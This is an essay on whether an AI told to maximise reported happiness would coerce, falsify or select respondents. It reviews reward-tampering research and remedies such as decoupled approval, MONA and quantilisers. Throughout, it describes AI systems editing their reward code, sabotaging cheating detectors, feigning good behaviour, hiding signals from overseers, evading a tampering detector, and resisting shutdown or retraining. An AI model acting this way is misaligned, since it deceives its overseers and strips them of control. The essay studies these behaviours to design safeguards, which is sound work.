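Loosemore's critics mostly attacked the second step. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of his argument in which he took part, one participant answers no to the title's question. The participant argues that the AI would listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs, so it would know that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would still act the same way, because it had been programmed to make people happy rather than to do what the programmers wanted. This reply is often shortened to "the genie knows but doesn't care".

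Suppose the survey AI is comparing two plans. Building hospitals would raise the mean answer to 7.5 and delight the programmers, while editing the database would raise it to 10 and horrify them. The AI predicts both scores and both reactions correctly, ranks the plans by expected S, and edits the database. A better understanding of the programmers would help it hide the edit, but wouldn't reverse the ranking, because their wishes aren't part of S.

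The fourth step fails for a similar reason. The AI can be as humble about its beliefs as Loosemore expects. It might think there is a 5% chance that the edit won't work, and it would welcome advice on that. But it has no reason to ask whether S is the right thing to maximise unless somebody built it to. One of the critics suggests that Loosemore's doctrine is really about infallible goals, and that an infallible goal contradicts nothing the AI knows about its own reasoning.

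Loosemore replied that his doctrine was only shorthand for an AI that can see that its plan conflicts with everything known about the goal's purpose, and is built to go ahead anyway. Another participant pointed out that he had earlier described a different machine, one that can't suspect its own reasoning. Loosemore later accepted that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the behaviour he had criticised. He wasn't worried, because he thought an AI built that way would behave incoherently throughout its development and never learn enough to outwit humanity.

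This concedes a lot, because it replaces the claim of a contradiction with a prediction about which designs can become powerful. The prediction may be right, but the survey AI is a poor example of it. While that AI is weak, its best plan is to cheer Ana up, so nothing in its early development need stop it from becoming powerful.

One participant in the discussion was dissatisfied with both sides. He argued that whether an AI's goals stay fixed depends on how it is built, so the critics were also treating one design as universal. The reply was that an AI able to revise its values must use some process to do so, and that process is then the fixed part. The question doesn't arise for a strong optimiser, which by definition ranks plans by expected S. It stays open for other systems, and Loosemore's argument is most likely to hold for an AI whose goal leaves the details for people to fill in,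 because such an AI would treat a protest as information about the goal itself.

The checking code is meant to make the AI take account of people's wishes again. Yudkowsky considered a similar device in a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes. He wrote that an AI that aims to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this baffling, because an AI that has to ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain.

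He has a point, and the answer depends on how the check enters the AI's decisions. If approval is one more quantity to maximise, a yes from a rewired programmer counts as much as any other yes, and the order of events doesn't matter. A strict rule that the AI may do nothing until the programmers agree would also forbid the rewiring. But the AI would still choose how and when to ask, which details to include and perhaps whom to ask. "May I remove the main causes of low answers?" could get a yes from someone who would refuse if they knew the plan.

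The programmer's yes is a report of the same form as Ana's, r = f(h, x), where h is now what the programmer would really think of the plan and x is everything else that affects the answer. An AI that gains from a yes has the same reasons to influence x as it had in the survey. One of Loosemore's critics says that a conscience the AI can exploit "isn't very binding". The check would still catch honest misunderstandings, and it would work better against an AI that isn't much more persuasive than its programmers.

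### What language models have changed

In 2006 nobody could point to a machine that could correctly interpret "make people happy". Today's language models readily produce explanations that the phrase doesn't cover drugging people, wiring their faces into smiles or rewriting their survey answers. Hibbard was largely right on this point. A system that learns from enough human language picks up something close to the human consensus.

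It also matters when the AI learns the concept. In an e-mail of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky answered Hibbard that nobody hands an AI its code to look over and correct, because "the AI *is* the code". He argued that it would learn a crude idea of a smile early on, when it couldn't yet make molecular faces and nobody would think to correct it about them. By the time it could make them, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh the programmers' frowns. Language models, by contrast, acquired a good working idea of happiness while they were still far too weak to do anything of the kind, so a designer can now start from that idea instead of from a few labelled photographs.

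They also mostly act on the intended meaning of a request, because companies train them to. So training can give a system a motive to do what it understands was meant, at least at this level of capability. How reliably it does so is disputed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the question in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The result comes from a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code and found that the models also declared themselves to be Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares read this as mildly good news, since good behaviour might spread from one area to another in the same way.

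They doubt it would help with a superintelligence. A model's idea of goodness may only resemble the real thing, and they expect the difference to matter once a very powerful system pursues that idea as hard as it can. They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving what it does. Their example is ChatGPT, which eggs on people suffering from psychosis even though it says they should not be egged on.

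Yudkowsky has been on one side of this dispute for more than twenty years, and the page offers an argument with examples, not an experiment. The ChatGPT case shows that a model can state the right principle and break it, but not why this happens. Training on users' approval may have taught the model to agree with people even when it could recognise that doing so was harmful. Or the model may not have recognised that this user was psychotic, which would be a failure of understanding. One way to find out would be to show the model the same conversation afterwards and ask whether its replies were harmful. If it recognised the harm every time but kept giving such replies, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

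## The view that a trained system would pursue something else

The arguments so far assume an AI that tries to raise S. But most of today's AI systems get their behaviour from training, and a system trained on happiness reports need not end up pursuing them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, finds this mildly reassuring, while Yudkowsky and Soares accept much the same premise and think it makes things worse.

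### What a reward does to a network

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a tiny network has one parameter, θ, and chooses between two messages to send to Ana. It sends message A with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5. The network sends A, Ana reports an 8, and the recent average is 6. A simple training rule called REINFORCE then changes θ by

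step size × (reward − recent average) × (1 − p)

With a step size of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and p rises to about 0.525. If Ana had reported a 4, p would have fallen to about 0.475.

Ana's 8 appears only in the calculation that changes θ. The network doesn't need to receive it as an input, and nothing in the rule gives the network an idea of reward or a wish for more of it. The update just makes the network send A a little more often. In a large network, the same kind of rule strengthens whatever processing led to the well-rewarded action, which could be a disposition to cheer people up, to shorten hospital queues or to ring people on sunny days.

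### Pizza, rubbish and the button

Turner uses this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) to argue that training will not usually produce a "reward optimizer", his term for a system that reliably chooses the reward over doing the task when it can have only one. If such a system ran the survey, it would choose a 10 in its memory, even if people's answers were no happier, over happier answers that never reached its memory.

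Turner's first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts are about reward. If the person had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would be strengthened, and they could gradually come to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever thoughts the agent was already having.

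He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Eventually the robot works out that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner asks why it would want that, when training has strengthened only its thoughts about rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish might even avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer clears rubbish.

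Some mathematical theorems seem to contradict Turner, since they prove that certain learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. He replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where a system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the conditions did hold, he says, your brain's learning algorithm could force you to travel across the world for cocaine.

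Turner also answers the objection that training should select systems that want reward because it selects systems with high reward. He argues that it selects equally for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things. He agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but AIXI maximises reward by definition, and he knows of no trained system that becomes more like AIXI as it improves.

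This shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but it is weaker evidence that reward-seeking is unlikely, especially here. The robot can clear rubbish all day without thinking about the button, but the survey AI has to think about reports constantly. Many of the plans that training strengthens will therefore include a step like "this will raise the answers". In this respect the AI resembles the diner who was already thinking about reward circuitry. It could still learn to value people's answers without valuing the number in its own memory. Turner also concedes that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure.

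His collaborator Quintin Pope adds that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. Pope classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, though people would lose control of the button either way.

### A chatbot called Mink

In "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to argue that training doesn't determine what a system wants. Evolution favoured reproduction, but humans ended up with a sex drive, hunger and a desire for status, and now some use contraception or join monasteries.

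Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Mink, a chatbot whose makers want to maximise users' engagement. Scott Alexander describes four versions of the example in his Astral Codex Ten review of their book. In the simplest, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to chat all day and express constant delight. They call this a toy example, too simple to be realistic.

With "one minor complication", Mink prefers artificial conversation partners to real ones, so it kills everybody and talks to AIs it has built to be permanently delighted. With a "modest" complication, certain odd inputs trigger its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation does, so it has its artificial partners send it text like "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" forever. With a "big" complication, it prefers angry partners.

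Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications at once. While it was weak, Mink would say it wanted good conversations with people, because saying so kept its makers happy. It might not even be lying. Alexander compares it to someone who has never heard of opioids and sincerely says she wants ordinary human things.

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the book's website, says that developers get "brittle proxies" of the goal they train for. These are stand-ins that match the goal under familiar conditions but may stop matching it as the system becomes more capable. Another page, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, points out that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI whose odd drives merely coincide with helping will behave alike in ordinary cases. The government therefore couldn't tell which kind it had by watching the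 survey AI build good hospitals.

The argument that people would be in danger depends on a further claim, in the website's resources for chapter 5, that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". People need food, sleep and years of upbringing before they can express delight at a chatbot. If Mink's goal doesn't specifically require people, something that takes fewer resources will usually meet it.

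The story of Mink illustrates what could happen but gives no way to estimate how likely each version is. Evolution is also a single case, and plenty of people still want children. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay replying to the book, accepts that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will act in a new situation, but treats this as a different concern from the book's central argument. An AI could have quite inhuman motives and still behave safely if those motives led to acceptable actions in the situations that mattered.

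Turner's robot learns a goal close to its task, while Mink learns to pursue something that only accompanied the task. How much this matters depends partly on how hard the system optimises. "Make Ana sound cheerful on the telephone" is a fairly sensible goal for a weak system, but a strong optimiser could satisfy it with a recording.

### Whether a capable learner would find the signal

Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans for reward and can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Turner denies that training will usually produce such an agent. Defenders of Cohen's position therefore need to explain why a capable learner would come to model the reward signal and plan for it.

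One reason for this view is that training sometimes separates reward from the things that usually accompany it. Suppose the survey AI practises on 1,000 simulated towns, in each of which better services can raise the mean answer to 8. In 990 of them, nothing else raises the answers. In the other ten, asking the question just after a tax refund gives a mean of 9. A system that only improves services averages 8, while one that does whatever raises the answers most averages 8.01, so training slightly favours the second system. A more capable learner would find more such tricks, and the difference would grow.

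If no practice town has such a trick, or the system never tries it, the two dispositions earn the same reward and training can't distinguish them. A system could also learn "improve services, and ask after the refund", which also averages 8.01 but involves no general interest in reward. So the selection argument supports the claim that training favours systems that behave as though they wanted the reward in their practice towns, but it doesn't settle what they would do elsewhere.

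The choice of algorithm may also affect whether a system pursues reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question prompted by Turner's essay, notes that the writer gwern disagreed with him and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner focuses on rules like REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour without building a model of the world. Other systems search through possible futures for the one that scores best. But a simple rule can also produce a network that learns to model its surroundings and plan, and that network may aim at reward or at something else. Turner accepts that the algorithm affects which values develop, and suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation goes into search while it runs.

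Turner has since given up one of his arguments. In 2022 he argued that a system had no more reason to start out thinking about reward than about the blue walls of the room it was cleaning. In a later essay he accepts that, because a language model reads about reward before anyone rewards it, thoughts of seeking reward could be present early enough for training to strengthen them. He adds that a model may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and may act on it once it regards itself as a clever AI.

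### What models learn from cheating

Language models often exploit badly designed tests, and people sometimes cite this as evidence against Turner. Turner replies that the usual term, "reward hacking", covers two kinds of behaviour. The first, which he calls specification gaming, is doing well in an unintended way, as when a model writes the expected answers to a programming test into its code instead of solving the problem. The second is optimising the reward itself, as when a model overwrites its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. The survey AI would be gaming its specification if it rang people only on sunny days, and optimising reward if it set S to 10 in memory.

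Anthropic tested for the second behaviour in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Its researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with easily discovered tricks such as flattery and moving on to rarer and more blatant ones. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, which they had not trained it to do. Turner counts 8 edits in 33,000 trials and takes this as support for his view, while Anthropic's announcement gave 45 in 32,768. Both rates are far below 1%, but a model that ran a national survey would have many opportunities to tamper.

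In a later Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program stop early and report success.

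Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code that detects cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well behaved in about half of its responses. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave better in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

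MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Both versions earned high reward by cheating but ended up with very different dispositions. This is good evidence for the premise that Turner shares with Yudkowsky and Soares, since what a model learns depends on how it interprets the rewarded action as well as on the reward. The researchers chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable and taught the model how to exploit them, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

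The model may have sabotaged the cheating detector to protect future reward, or because it had learned to play the villain, so the experiment doesn't show that it wanted reward. Its written reasoning may not settle the question. Turner notes that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AIs talk in books, seeking reward as a means to some other goal, or expressing a real desire for reward.

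He has said he would be proved wrong if someone published a system that chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The behaviour would also have to come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. He predicts that this won't happen.

### If the goal is only a relative of the score

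Several conclusions about the survey AI hold only if the system literally maximises the signal it receives. Ring and Orseau's delusion box attracts an agent because the agent computes its success from its own inputs. Africa and Ting assume in their algebra that the agent adds up rewards. An AI that had learned to care about shorter hospital queues would gain nothing directly from a false score of 10 in the database. It might still falsify the record to stop the government from retraining it, as Pope suspected the robot would do with the button.

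An AI that had learned to value high answers would be much closer to the one in the original thought experiment. It would not value a 10 that appeared only in its own memory, but it could still threaten Ana or alter her brain to get a 10 from her. It might also replace her with a program, depending on what it had learned to count as an answer.

The argument that the AI would defend its position holds for almost any goal, provided the goal is long-term and the AI is powerful enough. Being switched off would interfere with shortening queues as much as with collecting perfect scores. For the same reason, good behaviour from a weak system remains poor evidence about a strong one. But people's survival may become less secure as the goal moves further from reported happiness. The simplest version of Mink keeps its users alive in cages because it still needs them to chat, while the version with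 one minor complication kills them.

An AI with a goal close to the signal could also be easier to bargain with. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers could fairly easily satisfy an AI that wanted people to reinforce its behaviour. It warns that this stops working as a safeguard once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity. Developers would find it harder to make such an offer to an AI that wanted strings of odd characters, particularly if nobody knew it did.

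Training on honest reports could also produce an AI that cares about Ana's life going well, since her answers tend to be high when it does. Such an AI would have no reason to change her reported 6 to a 10. But if caring about Ana and caring about her answers earn the same reward in every practice case, the reward doesn't make the AI more likely to learn the first.

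## The view that reports can be made a safe objective

A designer can try to make reported happiness a safe objective by changing how the reports reach the AI. There is a decent case for trying this, because people's answers are informative as long as hardly anyone has a reason to distort them. An AI that also had nothing to gain by distorting them could presumably keep learning from them.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that isolating or encrypting an AI's reward would hold up as the AI became more capable. They look for designs that give the AI no motive to interfere. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. They draw arrows from causes to effects. The AI can gain by altering the scoring program only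 if a chain of arrows runs from its actions through that program to its reward.

Cohen and colleagues are more guarded. They have concerns about all five approaches they discuss: myopia (making the agent short-sighted), imitation of people, quantilisation (picking a good plan at random instead of the best one), risk aversion, and inverse reinforcement learning (working out what people want from what they do). Each approach can be read as removing something their takeover argument needs, such as a long horizon or the pursuit of reward itself. It then matters whether that change lasts in a very capable system, and whether the system is still useful.

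### Tampering with the formula or with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two types. In reward function tampering, the agent interferes with the rule that turns information into reward. The survey AI would do this by rewriting the program that computes the mean. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule alone and feeds it misleading information. One of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Changing Ana's 6 to a 9 in the database, inventing respondents and threatening Ana are all input tampering.

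Selection is harder to classify. If the AI deletes unhappy people from the program's list, it has changed the rule, but if it lets them die, the program still works and the mean is accurate for the survivors. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from exploiting a badly chosen rule, and leave the choice of a good rule to others. An AI that rewired Ana's brain until she was sincerely satisfied would arguably not be tampering, since her answer would be true.

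### Whether to rewrite the scoring program

Suppose the AI again has to choose between improving hospitals, which would raise the average answer from 6 to 7.5, and cheating, this time by making the scoring program always return 10. An ordinary reward-maximiser would rewrite the program.

Current-reward-function optimisation changes how the AI makes the comparison. The AI still predicts the future answers, but it scores them with the program it has today:

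ordinary agent: S_later(answers later)

current-function agent: S_now(answers later)

If the AI rewrites the program, people will still answer 6, and today's program scores those answers as 6. Improving the hospitals scores 7.5, so the AI does that instead. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a design that could rewrite any part of its own code.

The AI may resist a change to its program even when the statistics office has good reasons for making it. Suppose the office plans to replace the overall mean with the mean for the unhappiest fifth of the population. The AI can foresee that it would then work for that fifth, leaving the overall mean at 7 instead of 7.5. Under its current program, the AI aims to maximise the overall mean, so it has a reason to stop the office from making the change.

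A variant doesn't resist changes to its program, because it plans as if it would go on maximising today's score whatever happened to the program. Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid world where the agent's program wrongly rewards collecting rocks, and the user will correct it to reward diamonds if the agent comes near. The ordinary agent rewrites the program to reward both. The agent that foresees its own change of aim avoids the user and collects rocks. The variant, which ignores the coming change, walks past the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds, as intended.

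An AI that doesn't care what happens to its program won't protect it from accidents or vandals either. The argument also assumes that the program affects the world only through the AI, which would be false if ministers read the formula and set their budgets by it. The main limit is that the method blocks edits to the program but not to the data, so today's program still returns 10 if the database is full of false 10s.

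### Treating the answer as evidence

Hibbard proposes dealing with false inputs by computing the score from the AI's own model of the world. If the AI changes Ana's 6 to a 10, its model still records that she said 6. Everitt and colleagues find that this can remove the motive for input tampering, provided the scoring program can correctly read the AI's beliefs. But they add that an AI trained to predict its observations has reason to represent only what future observations could reveal. Nobody observes happiness directly, so the AI might have a very precise model of what Ana will say but only a vague one of how she feels.

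A more thorough remedy makes happiness the goal and treats reports as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues discuss this for an agent that is unsure what its user wants, and the reasoning carries over. Suppose Ana is either satisfied with her life or not, and the AI starts by thinking each equally likely. A satisfied Ana gives a high answer 80% of the time and a dissatisfied Ana 20% of the time. After a high answer,

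P(satisfied) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After a low answer, the probability that Ana is satisfied is 0.2. If the AI threatens her, she gives a high answer whether she is satisfied or not, so her answer carries no information, the probability stays at 0.5, and the AI gains nothing. Falsified records and invented respondents are useless for the same reason. Asking alone doesn't raise the estimate on average, because high and low answers are equally likely and the resulting probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, average 0.5. To expect a higher estimate, the AI has to do something that makes Ana more likely to be satisfied.

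This removes the motives for coercion, editing and fabrication together, more neatly than any other remedy here. But it depends on the 80% and 20% figures being right. The AI can't learn them from data, because the true state is never observable, so the designer has to supply them. Suppose the designer forgets that a charming interviewer gets high answers from 95% of people, satisfied or not. The AI treats those answers as ordinary ones, and its average estimate rises to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, although nobody's life has changed. A system that learned by trial and error which actions were followed by high estimates would learn to hire charming interviewers.

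The AI also has a motive to get better evidence. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate people to find out what they want. So the AI might still threaten Ana, but to make her tell the truth rather than to make her say 10.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from answers to behaviour, but behaviour can be misread. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. They prove that a common way of learning rewards from choices can mistake the value of a means for the value of an end, and that in some environments even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible result.

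Their example has an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant step worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. If each visit to the goal requires 100 periods in the ordinary state and one unpleasant step, repeating the cycle earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per period. If the AI wrongly learns that the unpleasant step is worth +1, it values the cycle at about 0.21 per period and staying on the unpleasant step for ever at 1 per period. If Ana goes to painful physiotherapy so that she can walk again, an AI making this mistake might keep her there for life. The proof covers only their simple example, but they expect the problem to be much more general.

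### Asking what people would have said

An AI that treats answers as evidence could still change what Ana wants or who is there to answer. Another group of methods bases the reward on what would have happened if the AI had behaved in some fixed, harmless way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate this with a robot at a concert. It gives wristbands to adults at the door and later earns reward by selling drinks to people wearing them, so it starts giving everyone a wristband. They fix this by making the reward depend on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. The robot can't change that by handing out wristbands, so it serves the people it believes are adults.

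The same method could protect the list of people surveyed. The designers would count everyone who would have been on the list if the AI had done nothing, so removing Ana would no longer remove her score. They would still need a score for anyone who had died, such as Hibbard's rule that the dead count as maximally unhappy. The method could also discourage the AI from slowly changing what people approve of. The AI would try to please Ana as she would have been if it had left her alone, so it would gain nothing by gradually lowering her standards.

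The imaginary Ana becomes a worse guide as time passes. After ten years of better schools and hospitals, the real Ana may have good reasons to want something else. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore a genuine correction if people wouldn't have made it in the imagined world. A government that used the method would also have to trust the AI's account of a world that nobody can observe.

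### Rating the plan before it happens

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh would presumably give low ratings to threatening the respondents, editing the database and removing the unhappy. If so, this one rule blocks coercion, editing and selection, as long as Hugh recognises them.

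The drawback is that Arthur can do only as well as Hugh's judgement allows. An optimal agent might take an action whose results Hugh would love but could not have foreseen. Arthur passes up such actions because he goes by Hugh's opinion of the action rather than by its results.

Arthur also has to learn Hugh's ratings, and if Hugh rates actions after they happen, an action can change its own rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of an assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which may gradually turn the user into somebody who gives high ratings. Decoupling arranges feedback so that an action can't influence its own rating. At each step the system picks two actions independently. It carries out one, asks the overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

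Suppose the overseer thinks opening clinics deserves an 8 and doctoring the ratings a 2. Doctoring adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next.

| What the AI did | Rating recorded for clinics | Rating recorded for doctoring |
|---|---|---|
| Opened clinics | 8 | 2 |
| Doctored the ratings | 18 | 12 |

An ordinary learner gets a rating only for what it has just done, so it compares 8 with 12 and learns to doctor the ratings. The decoupled learner gets ratings for all four combinations. Clinics score 6 points higher than doctoring in both rows, which matches the overseer's real preference, so training favours clinics.

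This works because doctoring adds the same amount to every rating, but some actions raise only their own rating. Suppose the alternative to clinics is an advertising campaign that promotes advertising campaigns, which lifts the rating for campaigns from 2 to 12 and leaves clinics at 8. If the AI runs campaigns less than 60% of the time, their average rating is below 8 and training makes them rarer. Above 60%, training makes them more common. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that decoupling will still work if they are rare enough. So decoupling should stop an AI from getting people to rate everything more highly, but it may not stop an AI from getting them to rate one particular policy more highly.

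Their experiment is old but still a useful test. Agents in a simulated 3D world collected apples, and the computer stored their feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agents could push. The ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and got an average reward of 1.0 from apples. An agent trained on approval of its own actions, with no regard for later ratings, tampered in 18% of episodes and got 13.4. Decoupling reduced tampering to 6% and raised the reward to 13.7. An agent whose feedback didn't pass through the blocks also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the remaining tampering was probably accidental. Short-sighted approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling the rest.

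Uesato and colleagues also tried punishing tampering. They trained a detector that ended 98% of episodes played by an agent known to tamper. A new agent trained against this detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. This is a reason to worry about protecting a survey mainly by watching for fraud. The approval in these experiments also came from a program that already modelled the game well, whereas Hugh would have to judge unfamiliar plans that nobody had carried out.

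### Far-sighted approval, short-sighted training

If the survey AI drafts next year's questionnaire in January and the office conducts the survey in December, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the January draft with the December score, so training can favour questions that make people sound happy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), base each step's reward only on its immediate result and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The December score then doesn't count towards the January draft's reward. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

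The experimenters tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model much weaker than today's leading systems. In one task the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them, much as the survey AI might write its own questionnaire. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score rose while its code did badly on proper tests that the experimenters had held back. With MONA its measured score was lower but its code was better. The starting point was artificial, because the experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

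In a second task the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Unlike the MONA model, the ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

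The hidden code came back when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a measured outcome. They had a separate, frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries. Ana's answer in December is likewise a measured outcome of what the AI did in January, so the overseer can't use it to reward the January step. Training would have to rely on what officials *expect* to make people happy, and the reports could inform those officials only in a general way.

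Within those limits, the method blocks slow influence better than most. An AI trained this way is not rewarded now for making people easier to please next year. It also has no training incentive to build up control over the survey step by step, unless the overseer approves of each step. But Farquhar and colleagues say that the AI still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's present rating, and that the method does nothing about bad behaviour that pays off in a single step, such as flattery. This would include a threat to Ana that works the same afternoon.

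Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the method removes only the incentive that training supplies, so a model that had acquired long-term aims in some other way could still pursue them. The method also reduces performance. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor.

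### Optimising less

The remaining remedies keep the score, or drop it altogether, but stop the AI from searching for the highest one. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2015. It starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those that civil servants might suggest, ranks them by expected S, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose one in a million of those plans involves seizing the survey, and q is 1%. Even if every such plan is in the top 1%, the AI picks one with a probability of only

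0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. A maximiser would choose one every time. In general, a quantiliser can make any kind of plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original range.

This protects well against schemes that no civil servant would think of, such as rewiring brains, but poorly against ordinary fraud. If one plan in 200 would manipulate the figures, and doing so puts all of these plans in the top 1%, they make up half of that 1%. The small risks also add up, so an AI that makes 10,000 such choices would seize the survey about once on average. Lowering q improves the plans but weakens the guarantee.

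An AI that imitates a competent official is not scored on the happiness it reports, so a higher number gives it no reason to threaten Ana. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, says that a short-sighted imitator has attractive safety properties in theory because a person would take only safe actions, but warns that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. Two of the three people who raised the concerns about imitation have since become fairly optimistic about it. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to six arguments that they would. An imitator would copy the official's habits, including any tendency to round up, and it would no longer be maximising reported happiness.

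A risk-averse AI considers several ways the world might work and judges each plan by its worst plausible result. Editing the database might produce a score of 10, or it might lead the office to shut the AI down and leave it with 0. Better hospitals might produce a 7 or, at worst, a 6. The cautious AI chooses the hospitals, and it would also avoid coercion and fabrication if it thought they might go badly wrong. But if it thinks the office might shut it down next year even if it behaves well, it may have more reason than a bold AI to remove the office's ability to do so.

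## Coercion, editing, fabrication or selection: which raises the score most

None of these remedies stops every kind of cheating, so it still matters which kind an AI would choose if it tried to maximise the score itself. That choice depends first on the scoring rule.

Suppose ten people report 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The reports add up to 60, and the mean is 6. If the AI makes everyone one point happier, the person at 10 can't report a higher number, so the mean rises to 6.9. If it threatens everyone into answering 10, or changes all the answers to 10 in the database, the mean is 10 and the sum is 100. If it removes everyone except the person who answers 10, the mean is also 10, but the sum is only 10. If it leaves the ten people alone and invents 990 others who all answer 10, the mean is 9.96 and the sum is 9,960.

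The last column of the table shows a third rule, under which the statistics office fixes the roster of ten people in advance, ignores answers from anyone else, counts a missing answer as 0 and always divides the total by ten.

| What the AI does | Mean | Sum | Fixed roster, missing answers count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Makes everyone one point happier | 6.9 | 69 | 6.9 |
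| Coerces everyone, or edits every answer | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Keeps only the person who answers 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Invents 990 people who answer 10 | 9.96 | 9,960 | 6 |

If the score is a mean, selection can raise it as much as coercion or editing can. Removing only the three people who answered 2, 3 and 4 raises the mean to about 7.3, more than making everyone one point happier would. If the score is a sum, removing people lowers it, but a single invented 10 brings the total to 70, one more than making everyone one point happier would. Ten real people can contribute at most 100 between them, whereas the AI can keep inventing respondents for as long as it has the computing power.

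Neither trick raises the score if the roster is fixed. A fixed roster also makes the choice between a mean and a sum unimportant, because both rank actions the same way when the population is constant (Grill, 2023, *The Sum of Averages*). Coercion and editing still produce a score of 10. The only fabrication left is submitting a 10 under Ana's name, which has the same effect as editing her answer.

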